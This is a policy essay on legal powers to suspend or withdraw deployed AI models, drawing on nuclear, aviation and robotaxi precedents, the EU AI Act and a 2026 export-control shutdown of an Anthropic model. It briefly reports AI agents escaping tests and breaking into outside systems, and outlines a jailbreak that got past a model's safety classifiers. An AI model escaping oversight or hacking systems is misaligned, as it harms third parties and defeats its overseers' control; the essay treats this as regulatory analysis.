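Running a nuclear reactor is illegal without the state's permission, whereas anyone may sell a toaster until someone finds a defect in it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) describes a nuclear licence as lifting a legal prohibition on a dangerous activity. If the authority revokes the licence, the prohibition applies again. The authority doesn't have to prove that each reactor is defective, because the licence holder must keep showing that it meets the conditions.

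The US statute *Revocation of licenses* (govinfo) allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revoke a licence because of conditions that would have justified refusing it originally. Existing licence holders therefore have to keep meeting the standard for new applicants.

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, normally requires a US agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency can skip this step if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. In aviation, according to the GAO, a company can usually keep operating while it contests the loss of its certificate, but an emergency order stops it immediately.

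The authority still needs evidence for an emergency order. Under the NRC's current rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations, a licensee that challenges an immediate order must first produce evidence that the order rests on suspicion or error. NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that "adequate evidence" supports it.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987, the NRC received a tip that operators at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were sleeping in the control room. A week later, it ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours (NRC, 1987). Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. Investigators had found that operators had slept or neglected their duties on various shifts for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known.

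The NRC acted because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the Philadelphia Electric Company would run the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The agency did not allege that the plant had a faulty pump or had harmed anyone. An AI regulator with a similar power could suspend a developer for careless security or monitoring without first proving that any of its models was dangerous.

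Getting permission to restart took two years. The company submitted a plan in August 1987, but NRC staff put it aside in October, partly because it didn't address the company's failure to find its own problems. The company then reorganised its management and wrote a new plan, which the staff accepted a year later. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million. Of the 39 control room operators, 24 had worked there before the shutdown. The company had retrained them all and replaced the high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

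A power that depends on the regulator's confidence gives the regulator a lot of discretion. In 2007 the NRC responded more mildly to sleeping at the same plant, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* could see no apparent reason for the difference. (The sleepers that time were security guards, which may be part of the explanation.)

### The DC-10, 1979

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing while taking off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

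The FAA first treated the problem as a defect in individual aircraft. It ordered inspections on 28 May and extended them twice over the following week, and inspectors kept finding cracks. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reported that a federal judge meanwhile ordered the agency to ground the fleet, reasoning that passengers could suffer irreparable harm while "all the airlines lose is money".

On 6 June the FAA used its emergency powers under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 to suspend the DC-10's type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design. The agency said the design "may not meet" the certification requirements. The suspension grounded all 138 DC-10s at US airlines. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, protested that the defects had appeared only in the earliest series, but Time noted that the engine mountings on the later ones were almost identical.

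The suspension lasted 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. At Time's estimate of $5 million a day, it would have cost airlines about $185 million. When the FAA lifted the suspension on 13 July, it required new inspections and a better stall warning before the aircraft flew again.

The FAA had also banned foreign DC-10s from flying in the United States. Foreign airlines challenged the ban in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (D.C. Circuit, 1981) and won, because a treaty generally requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates. An AI regulator could face the same limit if countries agreed to recognise each other's approvals of models.

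The FAA can ground a fleet without suspending a certificate. In November 2025, an MD-11, which is based on the older DC-10, crashed after losing an engine and pylon. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* describes how the agency grounded both types by ordering an inspection before further flight. That worked because there was a particular part to inspect.

### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. When officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day, the video they saw ended at the first stop. They learned about the dragging from another agency.

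On 24 October, the California DMV (2023) immediately suspended Cruise's permit to test driverless cars. It suspended the company's deployment permit the same day. The taxi in the accident had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds, and notes that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

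Two weeks later Cruise also announced a recall of 950 vehicles, to be remedied by a software update that would stop them from pulling over when they shouldn't (NHTSA, 2023). The update could complete the recall, but to regain its permits Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies behind the suspension, which included withholding information.

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its founder resigned and it laid off a quarter of its staff, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. In November 2024, it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later, before Cruise had regained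 its driverless permits. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* quotes GM citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the suspension was probably not the only cause.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed reactors that had no particular fault. A 2002 law banned new commercial nuclear plants and, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains, gave each existing plant an allowance of electricity that it could still generate. A plant had to close when it had used up its allowance. The law set no closing date, and operators could transfer unused allowance, generally from older plants to newer ones.

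The ban on new plants took effect at once, and existing plants closed later, one at a time. With the ban alone, those reactors could have kept adding risk for as long as their owners ran them.

This is a close legal precedent for a cumulative allowance that ends in withdrawal. It counted metered electricity, so nobody had to estimate a plant's risk to know when it must close. An AI regulator could similarly convert risk into months of operation. In the worked example, model A's hazard is 0.0004 a month and B's is 0.0001. A quota of 0.0024 would let A run for six months. If its developer switched it off after five, the unused month could keep B running for four more. The regulator would still need risk estimates to set the quotas, but it could settle those estimates before the models started using their quotas.

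In late 2010, a new government allowed the plants to generate extra electricity, enough for about 12 more years each on average. The Fukushima nuclear accident happened in Japan three months later, and the government ordered the older reactors offline for three months. In August 2011, a new law permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors, cancelled the extra electricity, and set closing dates for the other nine, ending in 2022. An energy shortage delayed the last closures until April 2023. The industry outlet World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) criticises the government for acting without independent advice on the plants' safety.

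The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law. In December 2016 the court upheld most of it. The court held that lawmakers could respond to Fukushima even though it had revealed no new danger in German plants and had changed only the public's awareness of the risk. The closures were not expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the plants. But they did restrict the owners' use of their property, and the court considered separately whether each kind of loss required a settlement.

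| What the companies lost | Settlement required? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operating licence itself | No | A licence to run a dangerous plant is not property |
| Extra electricity granted in 2010 | No | It was a recent political grant that the companies had done little to earn |
| Electricity allowance from 2002 | Yes, if a company could not use it up in its own plants | It had compensated owners for the original phase-out |
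| Investments made between December 2010 and March 2011 because of the extension | Yes | The law had encouraged companies to rely on it |

A settlement did not have to be money. The court pointed out that, with different closing dates for individual plants, owners could have used up the 2002 allowances without delaying the end of the phase-out. It also gave weight to whether an owner was responsible for the reason behind a closure, which would help a developer that had followed all the rules.

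Lawmakers had until June 2018 to correct the law, but in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that they had not done so. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies €2.428 billion, according to ANSA's *Germany to compensate energy firms 2.4bn euros for nuclear* (2021). Based on the figures in DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*, about 95 percent went to Vattenfall and RWE, the two companies that could not use up their 2002 allowances. The reactors stayed off throughout the decade-long dispute over money.

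### Recall and revocation compared

| | Recall | Suspension or revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A product has a defect or fails a safety standard | The holder no longer meets the conditions, or the law ends the permission |
| Burden of proof | The agency must prove the defect if the maker contests it | The agency needs evidence for its order; the holder must show that it is fit to resume |
| What it reaches | The affected products, including those already sold | The whole licensed activity, within the authority's jurisdiction |
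| Speed | Often months, or years if the maker resists | From seven to 22 days between the tip or accident and the order in the three US cases |
| Compensation | The maker normally pays for the remedy | Usually none for a holder at fault; sometimes due when the state closes a sound plant |
| Route back | Repair or replace the product | Satisfy the authority; no route back after a permanent phase-out |

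Revocation suits an exhausted allowance better than recall does, but most existing grounds for revocation don't cover this case. When a shared allowance runs out, every developer may have met every condition of its licence. In that case, unlike the NRC and the DMV, a regulator would have no misconduct to cite. Giving a developer a chance to comply would also be pointless, because it cannot undo the risk its rivals have already imposed.

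The NRC may revoke a licence on any ground for refusing one, and a similar rule for AI might get round this. Suppose an AI regulator refuses to license new models once the allowance is exhausted, because any further hazard would exceed it. If an existing model needed a new licence that day, the regulator would have to refuse it for the same reason. Under a rule like the NRC's, the regulator could therefore withdraw existing models on the same grounds.

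A developer could reply that the cases differ because people already depend on the existing model. That is a good argument for a transition period or compensation, as in Germany, but a weak one for letting the model run indefinitely. The NRC's rule also only permits the agency to revoke a licence, whereas a halting rule meant to guarantee withdrawal would have to require revocation.

Germany's phase-out shows that lawmakers can close sound plants through a general law, without blaming any operator. But if lawmakers started work on such a law only after the allowance ran out, the delay would add risk. Germany passed its law about five months after Fukushima, and used the moratorium to keep its older reactors off in the meantime. In the worked example, five months at 0.0007 a month would add 0.0035 of risk, or 17.5 percent of the original allowance.

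### Writing withdrawal into the permission

Lawmakers could avoid that delay by including withdrawal in the terms of the permission to deploy a model. It would cover everyone who ran the weights, including the developer's own staff, and would end when a named body declared the allowance exhausted. Customers would know from the start that they might lose the model.

Such a term would also weaken later claims for compensation. The Federal Constitutional Court held that if public rules govern the use of a property when its owner establishes it, the constitution generally protects only the uses that those rules allow. A developer that accepted the withdrawal term could hardly claim that it had expected to run the model forever. But governments would have to be careful about relaxing the term later. Germany's 2010 extension lasted only months, but it gave companies a new claim to compensation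 for money they had invested because of it.

The withdrawal should stay in force during any appeal, as Cruise's suspension would have. But the conditions for reinstatement need to differ from Cruise's, because the developer may have nothing to correct. The regulator could restore a model if assessors found that they had overestimated the risk already incurred, or if lawmakers set a new allowance.

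The main drawback is uncertainty. Under a shared allowance, a careful developer could lose its model because of a reckless rival, and investors would take that into account. Separate quotas, like those of the German plants, would give each developer more control over how long its models lasted. Lawmakers would then have to decide how to divide the allowance, and established companies would probably argue for shares based on their existing business.

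### The missing licence

A more basic objection is that the United States has no general licence for frontier AI models, so there is none to revoke. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would come closer to a licensing system by letting the government block dangerous releases, but it is only a proposal.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require them to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

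China comes closer to licensing. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Authorities can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. But the assessments deal largely with prohibited content, and the rules exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public, which could include a frontier model used only by its developer's researchers.

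Lawmakers could create a licence for this purpose, but they would need an agency that could assess frontier models and apply the rules to internal use. They would also have to decide how to treat models released before the law took effect. If the licence covered only new models, all four models in the worked example could keep running after the allowance was exhausted. Lawmakers could instead give existing closed models provisional permits with the same withdrawal term, and require their developers to apply for full permits by a fixed date. These developers would have a stronger claim to compensation than those who released models later, because they had invested before the term existed.

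## Legal powers over deployed models and the June 2026 withdrawal

If a model has no licence to revoke, a government needs another legal power to force its withdrawal. The EU's AI Act contains such a power, which the European Commission has not yet used, but the main American state laws on frontier AI do not. In June 2026, the US government used export-control law to bar foreigners from accessing two new models, and the developer then switched both off for everyone.

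### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to make three kinds of request to providers of general-purpose models "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It can ask for better safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

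The Commission can ask for safeguards only after a worrying evaluation, but the text sets no such condition for withdrawal, even though that is the most drastic request. A court would probably still expect evidence that withdrawal was necessary.

If a provider doesn't comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). But the Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so a provider willing to pay the fine could leave it running. The power also covers only the EU market, so withdrawing a model there would not reduce the danger from its use elsewhere.

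Christoph describes withdrawal as the last stage of an escalating process. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, first asks for documents. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of scientific advisers raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. It can then request measures under Article 93.

Before making that request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

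Once a risk allowance has run out, a settlement like this has the same weakness as a recall that ends in a repair, because the model's remaining hazard would keep adding to the total after the Commission closed the case. The Commission could skip the optional dialogue and request withdrawal immediately, but Article 93, like the NRC's power to revoke a licence, permits this without requiring it.

### What the Commission has done so far

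The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received one.

By then the public knew that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. When a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents at a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI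 models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission has moved slowly since then. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urge the EU to use all of its powers if necessary, up to fines and removing models from the market.

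*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations might open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had gained the power to request a withdrawal four months earlier but had not announced using it.

Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could ask a developer to withdraw a released model but might have no power over a more dangerous one still in testing.

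The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030. An office that struggles to evaluate one model would find it even harder to track the total risk from all of them.

### The Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. The safety chapter, reproduced in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

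Measure 4.1 of that chapter requires each company to decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the company must define measurable tiers of risk and leave a safety margin, because tests can miss a model's abilities and users can bypass safeguards.

Measure 4.2 allows the company to develop and deploy a model only if its risks are acceptable. If they become unacceptable, or may soon do so, the company must take corrective action, which can include restricting use, withdrawing the model from the market, strengthening safeguards and reassessing the risks.

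This is the closest thing the EU has to a duty to withdraw a deployed model, but the company sets the standard itself and can choose a milder remedy. Like a monthly cap, Measure 4.1 doesn't require anyone to add up risk over time.

A company could close that gap without any change to the Code. Its tiers can be based on calculated risk, so it could define one of them as a cumulative total. Once the model reached that total, its risk would be unacceptable by the company's own definition and Measure 4.2 would apply. Better safeguards couldn't lower the total, so of the listed remedies only withdrawal would stop it from rising. But the allowance would apply only to that company, and its rivals could choose much larger ones or none.

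Older models have more time. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law expressly allows the state to order a developer to withdraw a model.

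The bill that the New York legislature originally passed would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law.

SB 53 provides an indirect route to withdrawal. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own published frameworks. If a company's framework promised to take a model down in certain circumstances, the state could fine the company for failing to do so. But the law doesn't require companies to make that promise, and the prospect of a fine gives them a reason not to.

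An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt directly with shutdown for models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to make sure that it could promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and all versions derived from it, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

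Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the state would not have decided when they had to. In the worked example, the developers of closed models A, B and C would have needed to be able to shut them down, but the developer of open-weight model D would not have had to stop copies on other people's computers. Legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control after critics pointed out that developers who released their weights could not otherwise comply.

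### What developers have promised

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: if interim safeguards were inadequate, replace the deployed model with a less capable one; if security was inadequate, delete the weights | February 2026: regular risk reports and public safety goals, with many stricter measures recast as recommendations for the whole industry |
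| OpenAI | December 2023: not continue deploying a model whose risk after safeguards was "high" or worse | April 2025: sufficient safeguards before a highly capable model is deployed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready | September 2025: a review of the safety case before launch, and before some large-scale internal uses |

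Anthropic's 2024 policy was the most explicit about models already in use. It treated removal as the last step, after temporary measures such as blocking certain requests, and allowed the model to return once safeguards were good enough. The 2026 policy relies more on the company's judgement. Anthropic argued that its holding back could do little good if less careful developers carried on.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar escape clause. The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change publicly and judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

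The later versions cover when to release a model more fully than when to withdraw one. All three companies have signed the Code of Practice, so Measure 4.2 is now a firmer commitment to deal with a deployed model than much of what they have promised on their own. None of these promises depends on cumulative risk.

### The release and shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 with restricted access. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the best human experts.

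To keep the public version from doing the same for criminals, Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a request that narrowly got past them would still fall short of anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite these filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Senior officials learned of the problem when a US company contacted them, according to public reporting cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

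On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

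Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers within hours. It had complete technical control over the models, and almost all of the delay came from the three days it took the government to learn of the problem and act.

The order affected only the two newest models. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. Their continued availability also limited how much the order could reduce overall AI risk. A halting rule meant to stop total risk from rising would have to address the older models too.

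### Two accounts of the same flaw

The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the model down, and the company refused. Sacks described the flaw as making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

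Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote on the day of the order that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

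Anthropic later found that weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities. One of them, Kimi K2.7, was made by the Chinese company Moonshot, so an order to Anthropic could not affect it. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited the flaw.

Anthropic and the officials may have been answering different questions. Anthropic compared what the Amazon researchers had obtained with what other models could do. Officials also had to consider what someone might obtain from a very capable hacking model by developing the technique further. A method that has so far exposed only minor flaws can still be a warning that the model's filters are weaker than the developer thought.

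Even so, the public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious this flaw was. The company named the models it had tested, so others could try to repeat its results, while the government published neither its evidence nor the order. The dispute ended with a filter aimed at one technique, which also fits a narrow flaw, since such a filter would be a poor remedy for a method that unlocked everything.

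The evidence leans towards Anthropic having refused to act. Its statement on 12 June did not mention an earlier request, but *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If Anthropic was sure that the flaw was harmless, keeping the model available was defensible. But the decision also shows why a regulator might not want to depend on a developer's judgement about when to withdraw a model it has just launched.

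Anthropic also objected more broadly that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely. This is a reasonable criticism of what triggered the recall. Anthropic did not object to the recall power itself, and repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

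### Whether using a model is an export

Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. But export law lets the Commerce Department quickly require a licence for a particular transaction by writing privately to one company, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. The department had often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the procedure as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

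Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first, in a 2018 statute, authorises temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation about military intelligence in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is hard to see how that regulation could justify a restriction on a Canadian lawyer or a German engineer living in California.

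US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order could apply to Anthropic's staff in the United States. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model. The order's legality therefore depends on what the government thinks the company exported.

| What might count as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
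|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who might obtain them | The letter targeted the models and did not identify particular answers |
| Access to the model | All foreign users | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

A control on the weights fits the law best, but Rozenshtein points out that it could have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the problem that worried the government.

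The government could also plausibly control dangerous answers, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain restricted goods and software. Instructions for using a controlled hacking tool could qualify. But to ban every foreign user on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

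The order apparently relied on the third interpretation. Mayer Brown notes that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as nobody transferred the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

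The government could reply that access to an AI model gives away more than access to ordinary software. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. According to Harvard Law Review, the argument is unlikely to succeed because US rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the country as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the program's source code.

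Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, before a court had decided whether the order was valid. The model was off during the dispute. A regulator with clear statutory authority could act just as fast, and a court would be less likely to strike down that power when the regulator first needed it.

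### Effects on customers

The order came without notice, and customers lost Fable 5 while they were using it. The model had been out for three days, so few businesses can have had time to make it essential to their work. If the order had come a year later, customers would have had far more to rebuild, so the episode is weak evidence that a government could withdraw an established model as easily.

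The June 2026 withdrawal changed what customers had to plan for. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check the nationality of people who use AI. A company with such checks could keep its American staff connected under a future order, although collecting that information about every user would raise its own problems. Cornelißen recommends that developers build their software so they can switch models by changing a setting, and that project managers treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk from ordinary outages.

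Customers and developers also worried that the government might intervene again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Officials' handling of the order made this worse. The letter became public only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

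Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. These events don't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but the government had published no standard against which anyone could check its decision.

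### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. According to Bove, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the version with more. The decision makes sense if the main danger is misuse by strangers, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. It makes less sense if the danger comes from the model itself, because a model that might act against its operators would be no safer at a trusted electricity company and could do more harm there. Under a halting rule that covers weights, the withdrawal ended by 26 June, when the same weights were back in use at a hundred organisations.

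On the same day, another developer announced that it was, at the government's request, releasing its next models to only a small group of partners at first. That arrangement was voluntary, and holding back a model that nobody depends on yet is much easier than withdrawing one later.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the new classifier. Specialists from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. The company promised to give officials earlier access to future models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

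Both sides could claim success. The government got the fix it had reportedly asked for originally, along with closer oversight of later releases. Anthropic got its model back without weakening its abilities, though programmers' harmless requests set off some extra false alarms. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, but other developers could not test their own models against that condition.

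### A short suspension and an exhausted allowance

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If it had been model A in the worked example, with a hazard of 0.0004 a month, and if nobody had used the same weights in any other form, the suspension would have avoided about 0.00025 of cumulative hazard. That is just over 1 percent of the original allowance. The new classifier may have reduced the hazard further after the model returned, but nobody has estimated by how much.

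The government was responding to one reported flaw in one developer's product. It had not added up the risk from all deployed models or set a limit on the total. The order was therefore closer to the grounding of the DC-10 than to Germany's phase-out of nuclear power. Once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, officials had little reason to keep the model withdrawn. They never had to decide what to do with a model that worked as intended but used too much of a shared risk allowance.

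Export law would be a poor tool for deciding whether to withdraw a deployed model. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered. This would address the complaint that officials had singled out one company, but the controls would still restrict only foreigners' access. A developer that learned to check its users' nationality could comply fully and keep the model running for more than 300 million Americans.

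## The case for compulsory withdrawal and the objections to it

A government with clear legal authority to withdraw models still needs a reason to use that authority when an allowance runs out and no model has misbehaved. The argument for requiring withdrawal has five premises.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The allowance limits total risk, not only newly added risk | Definition, chosen by whoever sets the allowance | It should govern new decisions only |
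| 2. Running models keep adding risk | Fact | Some add almost none, or prevent more than they add |
| 3. Withdrawal removes more risk than it creates | Fact | Users move to other models, and defenders lose a tool |
| 4. No milder measure keeps risk within the limit | Arithmetic, if premises 1 and 2 are true | Restriction or repair brings the risk close enough |
| 5. The limit outweighs users' reliance and lost benefits | Value judgment | People planned around a lawful product |

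If all five premises are true of a model, its developer should have to withdraw it when the allowance runs out. They can all be true of one model but not another, so the argument might justify withdrawing model A in the worked example but not model C.

### Whether the allowance covers models already running

Many limits apply only to new decisions. A town that caps the number of houses doesn't demolish any when it reaches the cap. Likewise, a developer that released a model while the allowance still had room broke no rule, and it seems unfair to treat the release as a violation later.

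But a running model adds to the total risk each month, whereas an existing house doesn't add to the number of houses. Keeping the model running is also a continuing decision, since the developer has to supply chips and electricity every day. The people exposed to a catastrophe have no reason to care whether the model behind it was released before or after a certain date.

A limit on new decisions can still control total risk if regulators count each model's whole expected hazard against the allowance at launch. With an allowance of 0.02 in cumulative hazard, as in the worked example, a developer that wants to run model A for two years at 0.0004 a month would have to reserve 0.0096. Running models B and C for four years each, at 0.0001 a month per model, would take another 0.0096 in total. Only 0.0008 would be left, so the regulator would refuse almost any further model, but A, B and C could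 run for the time their developers had reserved.

This version gives every model an end date, so it schedules withdrawals instead of avoiding them, although it doesn't require anyone to withdraw a model on the day the allowance is fully committed. It also needs a rule for mistaken hazard estimates. If assessors decide after a year that A's hazard was 0.0008 a month all along, A has already used its full reservation and should stop a year early.

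A harder objection is that past risk is irrelevant to what anyone should do now. If no catastrophe has happened, the risk from earlier months is over. Suppose model A's benefits justified its hazard the day before the allowance ran out. The next day, its benefits and hazard are the same, and only the running total of risk has changed. Someone who weighs the model's benefits against its hazard afresh each day would see no reason to switch it off.

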